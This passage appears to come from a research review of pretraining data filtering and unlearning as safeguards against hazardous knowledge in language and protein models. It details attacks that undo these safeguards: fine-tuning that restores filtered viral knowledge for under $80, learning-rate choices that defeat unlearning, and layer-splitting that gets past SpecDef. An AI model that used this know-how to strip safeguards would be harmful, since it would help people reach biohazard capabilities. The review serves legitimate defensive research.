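Loss masking keeps sentences coherent, but the model can still learn something about catheters from how people mention them. Removal prevents this by also putting placeholders in the context $x_{<t}$, which leaves gaps in the text.

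Rathi and Radford could not train models large enough to measure dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a proxy for hazardous knowledge and tried to preserve biology. Their largest model had 1.8 billion weights. They built the filter as follows:

1. They started with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's activations into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable idea. Claude described the features and picked out the medical ones, which left 600 after a quality check.
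2. They marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. They then extended the marking to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that "insert the" counted along with "catheter".
3. They used 8.2 million tokens labelled in this way to train a much smaller classifier. It reads the text in both directions, because the words on either side determine whether "virus" belongs to medicine or to computer security.
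4. They ran the small classifier over the whole pretraining corpus.

For any given loss of medical knowledge, models trained with the more precise token filter kept more biology knowledge than models trained with a document filter.

The main result was that an unfiltered model needed only one seven-thousandth of the training computation to predict medical text as well as the 1.8-billion-weight model trained with token removal. This *compute slowdown* was only about thirtyfold for document filtering. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

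The 7,000 figure probably overstates how much more medical knowledge the model lacks. A model that never sees medical words gives them extremely low probabilities, which is enough to make it score very badly at predicting medical text. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this effect in most of their experiments. On two medical exams, models scored near chance under both document and token filtering. Written answers, such as one filtered model's claim that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria", showed a clearer difference between the methods. When Claude graded answers to common health questions, token filtering had made them at least ten times less correct, and document filtering had done less damage.

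The slowdown also doesn't measure how hard it is to put the knowledge back. To test that, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the models on medical papers from PubMed until they predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. At 1.8 billion weights, document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens to reverse as unlearning with RMU, loss masking took 3 times as many and token removal took 13 times as many. Token removal therefore took almost nine times as many tokens to reverse as document filtering, a useful gain but far smaller than the gap between 7,000 and 30 suggests. Document filtering was only slightly harder to reverse than RMU in this test, a much smaller lead than the one over other safeguards that O'Brien and colleagues had reported for biology at 6.9 billion weights.

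Token filtering depends heavily on the classifier's accuracy. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's decisions at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering its threshold so that it removes more text, though the model then loses some general ability. The labels used to train the classifier matter less, since classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents were only slightly worse at marking tokens. Using these broader labels would help with hazardous subjects, for which a sparse autoencoder may not have suitable features.

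### Can a filtered model learn to refuse?

A developer may still want a model that knows little about a hazardous subject to decline questions about it instead of making up answers. Earlier research suggested that filtering would make this harder. Maini and colleagues had found that chat models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to jailbreak, and other researchers had found such models worse at recognising toxic text. A model might need to know something about a subject to recognise the questions it should refuse.

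Rathi and Radford tested this with their largest models. They trained each to refuse common health questions and answer ordinary requests, then tried it on new examples of both.

The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing ordinary requests notably more often. The model trained with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. Document filtering did badly because the model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

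They attribute the difference from the work on toxicity to what the model has to recognise. Toxic text uses familiar words in a hurtful way, so a model needs examples to tell it from harmless text. Medical text contains words that a filtered model has hardly seen, and unfamiliarity alone may be enough to trigger a refusal. In a further test that supports this explanation, the filtered models could tell medical text from other text almost as well as the unfiltered one, but they struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease.

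A developer who filters out dangerous biology can therefore probably still train the model to refuse questions about it, at least with token removal. Training it to answer questions on one filtered topic and refuse those on another would be harder. The experiment used no jailbreaks, so it shows that the refusals carried over to new questions but not that they would withstand an attacker.

### Training against the removed documents

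Filtering discards the hazardous documents. In November 2026, Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, put some of them to use. They ran gradient ascent, the crude unlearning method that raises a model's error on unwanted text, at regular intervals during pretraining. Like Rathi and Radford, they used medicine as a proxy, and their largest model had only about one billion weights. The procedure has four steps:

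1. A classifier ranks the documents in a web corpus by medical content.
2. The developer removes the highest-ranked documents until they make up 20% of the corpus, and sets aside the top quarter of what was removed.
3. The model trains normally on the remaining 80%.
4. After every 50 ordinary steps, the model takes one step in the opposite direction on a batch of the documents set aside.

The reversed steps use five times the step size of ordinary training at the same point, or three times for the largest model. They add about 2% to the computation.

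When Yao and colleagues applied gradient ascent to a finished model in 2023, it produced nonsense on every subject. In DETER, the ordinary training between the reversed steps seems to repair most of that damage. The optimiser, the software that turns gradients into changes to the weights, normally keeps a running record of recent gradients to smooth its steps. DETER needs two such records, one for ordinary steps and one for reversed steps. When both kinds of step shared one record, the model's error on biology rose far more, although its general performance barely changed.

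The table gives the number of PubMed tokens, in millions, that an attacker needed to make each model predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one.

| Weights in the model | Document filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Token removal | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
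| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, DETER required about twenty times as much fine-tuning as filtering alone. It reduced general knowledge slightly and biology knowledge moderately. Applying RMU to the finished filtered model added almost nothing, even though RMU processed as much medical text as DETER.

The timing of the intervention seems to matter more than the method. Glarou and Jaggi also applied gradient ascent to a finished filtered model with 521 million weights, using the same medical documents. This raised the effort needed to recover the medical knowledge by only 6%, whereas gradient ascent during pretraining raised it more than thirteenfold. The later procedure needed an extra term to protect general knowledge, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

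Starting the reversed steps after 60% of pretraining made recovery even harder but also did more damage to biology. The difference in resistance narrowed in larger models. Small models may need more training before medicine is distinct enough from other subjects to be suppressed separately.

Recovery took very few tokens in every case. The 2.09 million tokens needed to overcome DETER are 0.01% of the pretraining data. Each step of the attack used 40,960 tokens, so overcoming DETER took about 51 steps, compared with two or three for document filtering alone. That is a twentyfold improvement, but DETER is still easy to overcome.

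But a model that matches an unfiltered one on PubMed papers may not have learned much medicine. Glarou and Jaggi also measured how well the models predicted the correct answers to medical questions. When the filtered model with 521 million weights reached the target on PubMed, its error on those answers was slightly higher than before the fine-tuning. Apparently the fine-tuning had mostly taught it the style of medical papers. The token counts therefore probably understate how well filtering keeps out medical knowledge, and the same doubt applies to the recovery ratios that Rathi and Radford measured in a similar way.

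On the medical questions, DETER's advantage was smaller but lasted longer. The researchers continued the attack on the largest model to about 16 million tokens. At that point, the model still did worse than one trained with document filtering alone, but no longer worse than one trained with token removal.

Bioweapons text would also make up far less of a corpus than medical text does, leaving fewer documents for the reversed steps. The 20% cut caught 99% of the medical documents in a test, but more than half of what it removed wasn't medical. Any harmless document used in the reversed steps would train the model against useful knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi trained only one model for each setting and size. They left for later work a comparison with SGTM and the combination of reversed steps with token filtering.

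## 2025–2026: how durable is filtering?

In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on hazardous papers for 10,000 steps, and afterwards the models still did worse on the biology questions than an unfiltered model. The experiment did not show how much more fine-tuning it would take to undo the filter completely. The most direct evidence since then comes from models trained on genes and proteins instead of text, and it is much less favourable to filtering.

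### Models of genes and proteins

Biologists write DNA as a string made up of four different letters, and a protein as a string in which each letter stands for an amino acid. *Biological foundation models* learn from millions of these strings by predicting letters, much as language models learn from text. Scientists use them in research and drug development, but someone could also use them to make a virus more dangerous. Developers usually release them with open weights, and they are much smaller than leading chatbots, so modifying them takes little computing power.

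Filtering is easier for biological sequence models than for language models. Sequence databases record which organism each sequence came from, so a developer can remove viruses by looking up a label. Evo 2, a genome model from the Arc Institute, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. Its developers found that the omission made it substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins and hardly worse on other proteins, according to Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*.

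Those results describe models that nobody had tampered with. In late 2025, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tried to restore what Evo 2 was missing. (Boyi Wei had also worked on the attacks that undid RMU and TAR.) Their tests, called BioRiskEval, cover three abilities:

- *Predicting viral genomes.* How well does the model predict the genetic sequences of viruses that infect humans?
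- *Predicting the effects of mutations.* Does the model rank mutations in the same order as 16 sets of laboratory measurements? A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.
- *Predicting virulence.* Can a simple classifier use the model's activations to predict how lethal different strains of influenza A were to mice?

To test the first ability, they fine-tuned the seven-billion-weight version of Evo 2 on a genus of viruses with one species left out. Within 50 steps, the model predicted the missing species as well as it predicted harmless DNA of a kind it had seen in pretraining. This took 0.72 hours on an H100, a graphics processor that rents for about $4 an hour.

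Species in the same genus have similar genomes, so the model could learn about the missing species from its relatives. This recovery therefore isn't a sign of hidden knowledge like that in unlearned models. When Wei and colleagues left out a whole genus, fine-tuning on the rest of the family helped much less. In one family, 1,000 steps reduced the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts a sequence) by about 20%, and in another, 2,000 steps produced no significant improvement.

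Fine-tuning for 28.9 H100-hours, or about $116 at the same price, raised the correlation between Evo 2's predictions about mutations and the laboratory results from 0.034 to 0.164. That is close to the score of ESM-2, a protein model trained without this kind of filter. But 0.164 is a weak correlation, and there is no unfiltered version of Evo 2 for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the ability the filter had removed.

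Some of the ability was available without fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues trained linear probes (simple classifiers) on Evo 2's activations. The probes reached a correlation of 0.159 on mutations and 0.46 on virulence. Wei and colleagues concluded that the model had probably acquired harmful knowledge despite the filter.

Those scores overstate what Evo 2 had learned, because a probe also learns from its own training examples. The researchers ran the same tests on Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that had not been trained on DNA sequences. Evo 2 scored 53% higher on mutations and 77% higher on virulence, so Llama scored about 0.10 and 0.26. Llama therefore reached more than half of Evo 2's score on each test without training in genomics. The rest of Evo 2's score probably came from general patterns in the sequences that its developers had kept in its training data. Wei and colleagues acknowledge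 that the correlations are modest and don't show that Evo 2 is a real-world threat.

### A controlled test on proteins

The missing control came from the UK AI Security Institute, which published the study by Maiwald and colleagues on 26 October 2026. The team pretrained 23 protein models on the ESM-2 design, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. At each size, some models learned from the full database of about 49.5 million sequences and others from a filtered version. The filters came in nested tiers:

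| Tier | What the filter removed | Sequences removed | Share of the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All viral proteins, and other proteins with similar sequences | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |
| 1 | All viral proteins | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| 2 | Proteins from viruses that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| 3 | Proteins from viruses that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |

The team used two narrower tiers, for officially listed dangerous viruses and for influenza A, only to sort the test results. It trained the largest model only on the full database and on the versions produced by the two broadest filters.

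Filtering worked before any attack, and worked better on larger models. The main test measured how well a model guessed amino acids hidden one at a time. The tier 1 filter raised the error on viral proteins by 0.006 nats (the unit of the training error) in the model with 8 million weights and by 0.173 nats in the model with 3 billion. Since $e^{0.173} \approx 1.19$, the unfiltered 3-billion-weight model typically gave the correct amino acid 19% more probability than the filtered one. The filter changed the error on other proteins by no more than 0.008 nats at any model size.

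The filter also reduced the largest model's correlation with laboratory measurements of viral mutations by 0.124. The reduction wasn't statistically significant in models with 150 million weights or fewer. A third test used the model's internal attention patterns to predict which parts of a folded protein touch. On this test, the largest model lost 2.8 percentage points on viral proteins and gained 0.6 on others.

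Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the damage to the largest tier 1 model's amino acid predictions, counting only families with at least 20 test sequences. The unfiltered model had predicted retroviruses best, so filtering could do the most damage there. At 650 million weights, officially listed dangerous viruses accounted for 5.3% of the damage and influenza A for 0.3%. Filtering can only remove knowledge that a model would otherwise have learned, and ESM-2 is relatively weak on viruses. It might remove more safety-relevant knowledge from a better protein model.

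Removing more sequences brought diminishing returns. In models with 650 million weights, the tier 0 filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the tier 3 filter but damaged viral predictions only 1.6 times as much. The damage from the narrower filters was largely limited to the families they removed.

### Eighty dollars at most

The team then fine-tuned filtered models on the viral proteins that the filters had removed. They tested each model every 500 steps, or less often for the largest, and counted it as recovered on a given measure when it matched the unfiltered model of the same size.

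Models of every size recovered on both the amino acid and mutation tests. Restoring the 3-billion-weight model's amino acid predictions was the most expensive, taking 14 to 24 exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations). An H100 running at 34% of its top speed performs about 1.21 exaFLOPs an hour, so this took 12 to 20 hours and cost $47 to $79 at $4 an hour. Restoring the mutation scores cost $16 to $23 by the same conversion. Pretraining the model from scratch would have cost about $19,000.

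These are averages, and some individual mutation scores stayed below the unfiltered model's. Fine-tuning also made the model slightly worse on non-viral proteins, though this wouldn't matter to someone interested only in viruses. At 650 million weights, the error on non-viral proteins rose by 0.011 to 0.026 nats, which is more than the filter had raised it but far less than the gap of 0.36 to 0.44 nats that fine-tuning closed on viral proteins.

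The researchers trained only one model for each size and filter, and stopped pretraining at 150,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for the original ESM-2. The damage from filtering was still growing when they stopped, so a fully trained model might cost more to restore. But they tried only one kind of fine-tuning, and cheaper attacks may exist. The cost also excludes the work of finding the sequences, though most are public. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering isn't a robust safeguard on its own and suggest controlling access to the models or to the data. Their results give some support to data controls, because the models needed sequences from a viral family to predict that family well.

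### Would it cost less than $100 to undo *Deep Ignorance*?

Maiwald and colleagues also put a price on reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance*. They took the 17 hours on two H200 processors that O'Brien and colleagues had reported, and divided by the four fine-tuning runs:

$$\frac{17 \times 2}{4} = 8.5 \text{ H200-hours}.$$

They rounded this up to about 10 hours for a run that updates all the weights. At $5 an hour, that comes to $50.

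The 17 hours may not cover all four runs, though. O'Brien and colleagues wrote only that "these attacks" took that long, which could mean each of them. One run would then have taken 34 processor-hours and cost $170. The amount of computation gives another estimate. By the usual rule of six operations per weight and token, one run needed about

$$6 \times (6.86\times10^{9}) \times (3.05\times10^{8}) \approx 1.26\times10^{19}$$

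operations, or 12.6 exaFLOPs. An H200 has about the same top speed as an H100, so at 34% of it the run would take a little over 10 hours. An attacker with reasonably efficient code could therefore repeat the run for about $50, whichever reading is right.

But that $50 run recovered only part of the lost performance. Maiwald and colleagues say a recovery takes up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. In the original paper, the attack ended at that point, and the filtered models had partly resisted it. Nobody has measured the price of a full recovery. Running the attack several times longer would still cost only a few hundred dollars, although the model might learn less from each further pass over the same papers.

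Maiwald and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate also assumes the attacker already has a suitable dataset and knows how to fine-tune a language model. The first assumption matters more for text than for proteins, because anyone can download labelled viral sequences, while useful instructions for causing harm are scattered and some aren't public.

### Why the estimates differ so much

The table compares what it took to undo filtering in different studies. The dollar figures for Evo 2 assume $4 per H100-hour.

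| Study | Model | What the filter removed | What counted as recovery | Fine-tuning needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glarou and Jaggi | Language model, 1.03 billion weights | Medical documents | Predicts medical papers as well as an unfiltered model | 0.10 million tokens |
| Shilov and colleagues | Language model, 254 million weights | Wikipedia's biology articles | Predicts biology text as well as an unfiltered model | 85 million biology tokens |
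| Rathi and Radford | Language model, 1.8 billion weights | Medical tokens | Predicts medical papers as well as an unfiltered model | 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Language model, 6.9 billion weights | Documents on hazardous biology | Answers biology questions as well as an unfiltered model | Not reached after 305 million tokens |
| Wei and colleagues | Evo 2, 7 billion weights | Viruses that infect eukaryotes | Predicts a left-out species as well as harmless DNA | About $3 |
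| Wei and colleagues | Evo 2, 7 billion weights | Viruses that infect eukaryotes | Ranks mutations about as well as ESM-2 | About $116 |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Protein model, 3 billion weights | Viral proteins and similar sequences | Predicts viral proteins as well as an unfiltered model | $47 to $79, or 790 million to 1.3 billion tokens |

The token counts range from 100,000 to about a billion, and much of the difference comes from the choice of test. A language model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their style. This takes few examples and, as Glarou and Jaggi found, doesn't necessarily improve the model's answers to medical questions. O'Brien and colleagues tested answers from the start, and their models hadn't recovered after 300 million tokens. Protein sequences have no prose style to learn, so a protein model probably has to learn more about the sequences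 themselves.

Maiwald and colleagues first tested their models after 131 million tokens, too late to detect a recovery as fast as the one in the first row. They also used the same fine-tuning settings for every model size, whereas Rathi and Radford searched for the settings that restored each model fastest, as a determined attacker would.

The amount of knowledge a filtered model can recover depends on how much the unfiltered model knew. The protein models with 650 million weights had recovered on influenza A by the first check, because the filter had hardly changed their predictions for it. Quick recovery can therefore mean that the filter was easy to undo or that it had removed very little.

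### Does the cost rise with size?

The studies disagree about how the amount of fine-tuning needed to undo filtering grows with model size. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, larger models needed less fine-tuning as a share of their pretraining, but Maiwald and colleagues found that the share rose with size.

The disagreement comes partly from how each team trained its models. Rathi and Radford increased the training text in proportion to model size, so their largest model was trained on about 30 times as much as their smallest. Even if the number of tokens needed for recovery had grown tenfold over that range, it would have fallen by two-thirds as a share of training tokens. Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same 315 billion tokens, so the share rises whenever the number needed for recovery does.

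That doesn't explain everything, because Glarou and Jaggi also gave larger models more text, yet the number of tokens needed to undo document filtering fell slightly as their models grew, from 0.13 million to 0.10 million. The number rose for the protein models. Larger protein models learned more from each fine-tuning step, but the filter had also put them further behind, and the second effect was stronger, according to Maiwald and colleagues.

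The evidence for a rise is also weaker than it looks. Converted from computation to tokens, the protein results are 0.26 to 0.39 billion at 150 million weights, 0.92 to 1.05 billion at 650 million, and 0.79 to 1.31 billion at 3 billion. The last two ranges overlap, so the number of tokens may have stopped rising after 650 million weights. The dollar cost still rose because each token takes more computation in a larger model.

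None of these studies tested a model with more than seven billion parameters. Wallace and colleagues attacked the much larger gpt-oss-120b, but they didn't train it on the documents OpenAI had filtered out. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost of such training could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. It might, but the cost would have to grow enormously to stop a well-funded attacker.

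### O'Brien's second thoughts

In autumn 2026, O'Brien said publicly that he worried his paper *Deep Ignorance* had given "a too rosy picture" of filtering. The paper had reported the weaknesses but had mostly shown what filtering could do. He now thought it should have examined filtering from the attacker's perspective and stressed that filtering isn't enough for open-weight models, because attackers can fine-tune them or put the missing information in the prompt.

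O'Brien also withdrew the paper's argument that a model adds little when its user could find the same text with a search tool. He said he had been thinking of the chatbots of summer 2025. By autumn 2026 he was using AI agents to run his experiments around the clock, and they helped him enormously even though he could already write the code himself.

His example is about programming, which an agent can do entirely on a computer, whereas laboratory work still needs people and equipment. But the general point is persuasive. As models get better at long tasks, they become more useful to someone who gives them a set of papers to read and act on, whether or not they learned the contents in pretraining.

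O'Brien expects aggressive filtering to work for a time and then fail as models improve. In his view, a robust safeguard would have to stop an open-weight model from learning hazardous knowledge and from reasoning about it when it is supplied in the prompt. No method in *Deep Ignorance* could do both once an attacker had fine-tuned the model. He thinks this calls for new science more than scaling up known techniques, and he urged open-weight developers to start investing in it immediately.

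One reader replied that he had become more optimistic about filtering. Another asked which companies were treating it as a robust solution, since he had seen few statements about it from open-weight developers. OpenAI had called filtering an extra layer of defence and warned that people could fine-tune gpt-oss, so the published record shows little of the overconfidence that O'Brien feared.

A third reader thought the worry was misplaced because companies that advertise filtering tend to release weak models under the names of their strong ones. O'Brien disagreed and pointed to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which he considered too capable to dismiss. The reader agreed that the model Moonshot was demonstrating mattered, but he expected the company to later publish the weights of a weaker one.

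### Could a strong model work out what is missing?

Another objection dates from the announcement of *Deep Ignorance*, when a reader asked whether a filtered model might rebuild the missing knowledge from general science. Someone could describe what a device should do without calling it a bomb, and a model that knew enough physics and chemistry might design one. If so, a developer could prevent it only by removing the general science or weakening the model's ability to reason. The reader conceded that language models had so far been poor at this sort of invention, but didn't expect that to last.

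Shumailov and colleagues had made a similar argument about users who supply the premises in a prompt. In this version, the user does even less, because the model finds the premises itself. If this argument is right, filtering becomes less effective as models get better at reasoning, even if no attacker fine-tunes them.

The protein models provide some evidence that permitted data can partly make up for missing data. As model size increased from 8 million to 3 billion weights, the unfiltered models' correlation with measurements of viral mutations rose by 0.196. The tier 1 models, which had trained on no proteins labelled as viral, still improved by 0.071, about 36% as much. Fine-tuning the largest tier 0 model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins raised its correlation on viral ones from 0.141 to 0.214. In *Deep Ignorance*, harmless Wikipedia text did not improve the filtered language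 models' performance on hazardous biology, but laboratory results for other proteins are much closer to the missing subject.

The same study contains evidence against the objection. The unfiltered model also improved when trained on the same non-viral results, and stayed 0.091 ahead of the filtered one. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as models got larger, as it did for the language models that Rathi and Radford trained. If larger models were better at filling in what filtering had removed, the gap should have narrowed.

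However, the objection concerns models that can work through a problem step by step, and none of these models did so. They only predict sequences or text. The objection is a bigger worry for hacking than for virology, where somebody would still have to test a model's guesses by experiment.

The direct test would be to ask a filtered model for hazardous information without naming the things the filter removed. *Deep Ignorance* doesn't include such a test, and its models were too weak at reasoning for a failure to be much evidence that the filtering worked.

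## 2026: what unlearning is still used for

A developer can only filter the data for a model it hasn't trained yet. If a finished model is found to contain hazardous knowledge, the developer has to change that model or train a new one, so researchers kept working on unlearning in 2026. Some proposed methods intended to prevent fine-tuning from restoring the removed knowledge, while others tested existing methods more thoroughly than before.

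### Jobs that filtering can't do

The simplest remaining use of unlearning is to correct a filtering mistake. A filter lets some documents through, or nobody thinks to filter a subject, and tests of the finished model then reveal the knowledge. Unlearning can avoid the need to repeat pretraining, which took five days on 128 graphics processors for one of the small *Deep Ignorance* models. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports unlearning one topic from models with three to nine billion weights in about an hour and a half of training.

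Knowledge can become dangerous after a model has learned it, for example when biologists find a new use for a technique that seemed harmless. Filtering and knowledge localisation require the developer to choose which subject to target before pretraining. Unlearning can be done afterwards, but it only changes the copies the developer controls. A company can replace a closed-weight model on its own servers, but anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep the old version.

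Many developers who can't afford pretraining adapt someone else's open-weight model. They can unlearn a subject from their own copy, which may keep their product from giving dangerous answers, but anyone who wants those answers can download the original.

To protect an open-weight model, then, a developer would have to unlearn the subject before release, and the result would have to withstand fine-tuning.

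### Nine methods at five learning rates

The *learning rate* sets how far each step of training moves a model's weights. If a tester sets it too low, a weak safeguard can look strong because the attack barely changes the model. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (February 2026), Rosati, Zeng and colleagues checked whether nine safeguards had this problem. These included RMU, NPO, TAR, the sharpness-aware version of NPO, and RepNoise, which Rosati had helped develop.

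The researchers downloaded published models that other groups had treated with these methods, all versions of Llama 3 with eight billion weights. They fine-tuned each on 1,020 of the WMDP biology questions and tested it on the other 255. They did three runs at each of five learning rates, with up to 510 steps of six questions per run. They stopped a run early if the score passed 60% or if the model's perplexity doubled, which they took as a sign that training had broken it.

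The table shows some of the results. Each cell gives the average number of steps the model needed to pass 60% or, if it didn't pass 60%, its score after 510 steps.

| Model | Score before | Rate $10^{-6}$ | Rate $10^{-5}$ | Rate $3\times10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 25.9% | 55.8% | 30 steps | 23 steps |
| NPO | 28.2% | 50.6% | 40 steps | 46 steps |
| Sharpness-aware NPO | 27.5% | 45.6% | 43 steps | 63 steps |
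| RepNoise | 32.5% | 46.8% | 30 steps | 33 steps |
| TAR | 29.0% | 30.7% | 66 steps | 66 steps |
| Untreated Llama | 48.2% | 93 steps | 20 steps | 10 steps |
| *Deep Ignorance*, Strong Filter | 40.8% | – | 47.6% | 126 steps |

TAR seems to work almost perfectly at the lowest learning rate, but at ten times that rate an attacker needs 66 steps, or about 400 questions. All nine methods passed 60% within about 70 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$.

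Some of this rise comes from practice, since even the untreated model gained more than ten points. Unlike Deeb and Roger, Rosati and colleagues also didn't remove questions that draw on the same fact, so the models could have learned a few of the answers. But at the highest rate, the RMU model got about 100 more of the 255 test questions right after training on fewer than 140 questions, which is too little text to have taught it that much biology.

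The filtered model held out longest, passing 60% after about 760 questions, but in the original experiment the filtered models were still behind after 10,000 steps of training on research papers. The type of training text probably explains much of the difference. Training on questions from the same benchmark can teach a model the question writers' habits, such as making the right answer the longest. A cloze test would have helped to separate the effect of these habits from knowledge of biology. The filtered model is also a different, weaker model than Llama, so comparing their step counts doesn't give an exact measure of how much filtering helped.

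### Unlearning in the minor components

The nine methods didn't include Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), which Sondej and Yang proposed in 2025, because no model treated with it was publicly available. In May 2026, Xiao, Xu and colleagues built on CIR and suggested why unlearning is so easy to reverse (*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*).

Xiao and colleagues applied principal component analysis to a model's activations on the forget set to find the directions in which the activations vary most. A few dominant directions account for nearly all the variation, and the researchers think these represent what the texts have in common, such as their topic. The many minor directions represent details of individual passages. Unlearning moved the activations mostly along the dominant directions, and fine-tuning often reversed more than 90% of that movement. It reversed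 much less of the movement along the minor directions.

In their simplified model of training, the share of the change along direction $k$ that an attacker reverses in $T$ steps is roughly

$$1-\exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T),$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction and $c$ is a constant. Suppose $c\,\sigma_k^2$ is 0.1 for a dominant direction and 0.001 for a minor one. After 30 steps, the attacker has reversed 95% of the first change and 3% of the second. By this formula, the attacker would also reverse 95% of the second after 3,000 steps, but the researchers argue separately that training on related text can't reliably restore details that belong to other passages.

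Their method, Minor Component Unlearning or MCU, therefore removes the dominant directions from the activations $h$ before it calculates the unlearning loss:

$$\mathcal{P}_\perp(h)=h-\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\langle h,v_k\rangle\,v_k.$$

Here $v_0$ is the direction of the average activation and $v_1$ to $v_{K-1}$ are the top principal components. The loss then acts mainly on the minor directions. A developer can add MCU to RMU or to MLP Breaking, which makes the outputs of a layer's hidden units orthogonal to the original outputs. CIR also avoids the dominant directions, but it removes them from the gradient instead of the loss, so a developer can combine it with MCU.

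Using Deeb and Roger's test, Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned the model on some of the unlearned facts and asked it about the others. The table gives Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on WMDP questions, in per cent.

| Method | Biology: before → after attack | Cybersecurity: before → after attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.0 | 57.6 |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9 → 58.8 | 27.3 → 55.8 |
| MLP Breaking with MCU | 29.1 → 57.5 | 26.0 → 52.0 |
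| MLP Breaking with CIR | 22.1 → 29.7 | 20.2 → 37.2 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 31.6 |

With both additions, the model still scored close to chance on biology after the attack, a test that earlier methods had failed badly. Its MMLU score dropped by less than a point.

Most of the effect came from CIR, though. MCU helped little alone, and adding it to CIR lowered the biology score after the attack by 3.3 points. That is about the size of the standard error, roughly 3.5 points, because the biology test had at most 157 questions. A control experiment supports the explanation better. Removing random directions instead of the dominant ones left scores on both subjects about the same as with CIR alone.

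The main results also don't give the attack's number of steps or learning rates, which mattered a lot for the earlier methods. The developers ran these tests themselves, and the February study came too early to include MCU.

The test may also be easier for MCU to pass than for other methods. Fine-tuning on some facts reveals others only if the same mechanism is hiding all of them. MCU deliberately spreads its changes over directions specific to individual passages, so an attacker might undo the change for one fact without affecting the next. The facts could then still be in the weights, even though the model fails the questions. Finding out would require trying other attacks that had worked against RMU, such as searching for prompts or removing directions from the activations. Xiao and colleagues leave jailbreaks to future work.

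### Making fine-tuning itself fail

Instead of improving unlearning, a developer could try to stop anyone from training the model further. Rosati and colleagues proposed a way to do this, then showed how an attacker could get around it.

Training is stable only if the learning rate is small compared with the curvature of the loss, meaning how sharply its slope changes as the weights move. If the largest curvature is $L$, the usual safe rate is about $1/L$. Their method, SpecDef, increases the curvature without changing what the model does. It splits a layer's weight matrix $W=U\Sigma V^\top$ into two consecutive layers:

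$$W=\big(U\,\Sigma\,\tilde\Sigma^{-1}U^\top\big)\big(U\,\tilde\Sigma\,V^\top\big).$$

The diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ holds the singular values, which measure how much $W$ stretches its input in different directions. In $\tilde\Sigma$, the largest of these are multiplied by a huge number $\alpha$, and the extra layer cancels the effect.

To see why this disrupts training, suppose a developer replaces a weight of 2 with two weights in a row, 20,000 and 0.0001. Their product is still 2, so the model gives the same answers. But if a training step adds 0.001 to the second weight, the product jumps from 2 to 22. The attacker has to use much smaller steps, which eventually become too small for the computer's arithmetic to register.

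The researchers used a method called ELM to make a Llama model unlearn biology, then applied SpecDef to five of its layers. With $\alpha$ at 10,000, every attack at every learning rate broke the model within a few dozen steps, and its biology score stayed near 20%. In tests with $\alpha$ up to a billion, scores on general benchmarks changed by at most one point.

They also tested whether unlearning makes this resistance stronger. An $\alpha$ of 1,000 was enough to make all the attacks fail after gradient ascent with ordinary training on retain text, compared with 2,500 without unlearning. Rosati and colleagues conclude that combining the methods clearly helps, but the model unlearned with ELM also needed 2,500, so the benefit seems to depend on the unlearning method. The more basic reason to combine them is that SpecDef only preserves the model as it is. Without unlearning, the model will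 already answer, so an attacker doesn't need to fine-tune it.

SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, which removes one of the main reasons to use an open-weight model. An attacker who recognises the trick can also multiply the two layers back together. Rosati and colleagues prove that hiding the extra layers wouldn't be enough to fix this defence. If the largest singular value in any of $n$ layers is $M$, an attacker can reduce it to $M^{1/k}$ by adding at most $(k-1)n$ layers. For example, if $M$ is a million, splitting each layer into three reduces the largest singular value to 100.

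Experiments on a single protected layer agree with this. When $\alpha$ was a million, one extra layer reduced the effective multiplier to 1,000, but the attack still broke the model. Two extra layers reduced it to 100, and the model reached 60% on biology after 100 steps. Even when $\alpha$ was a billion, three extra layers were enough for the attack to succeed.

Protecting every layer increases the resources the attack needs. On a model with 360 million weights, the attacker had to make the protected model about four times as large to undo an $\alpha$ of 100,000, and ten times as large to undo an $\alpha$ of ten million. Memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes, which still fits on many gaming graphics cards. The resources needed grow in proportion to the size of the model, but the defender can increase them only slowly, because each additional layer lets the attacker cope with a far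 larger $\alpha$.

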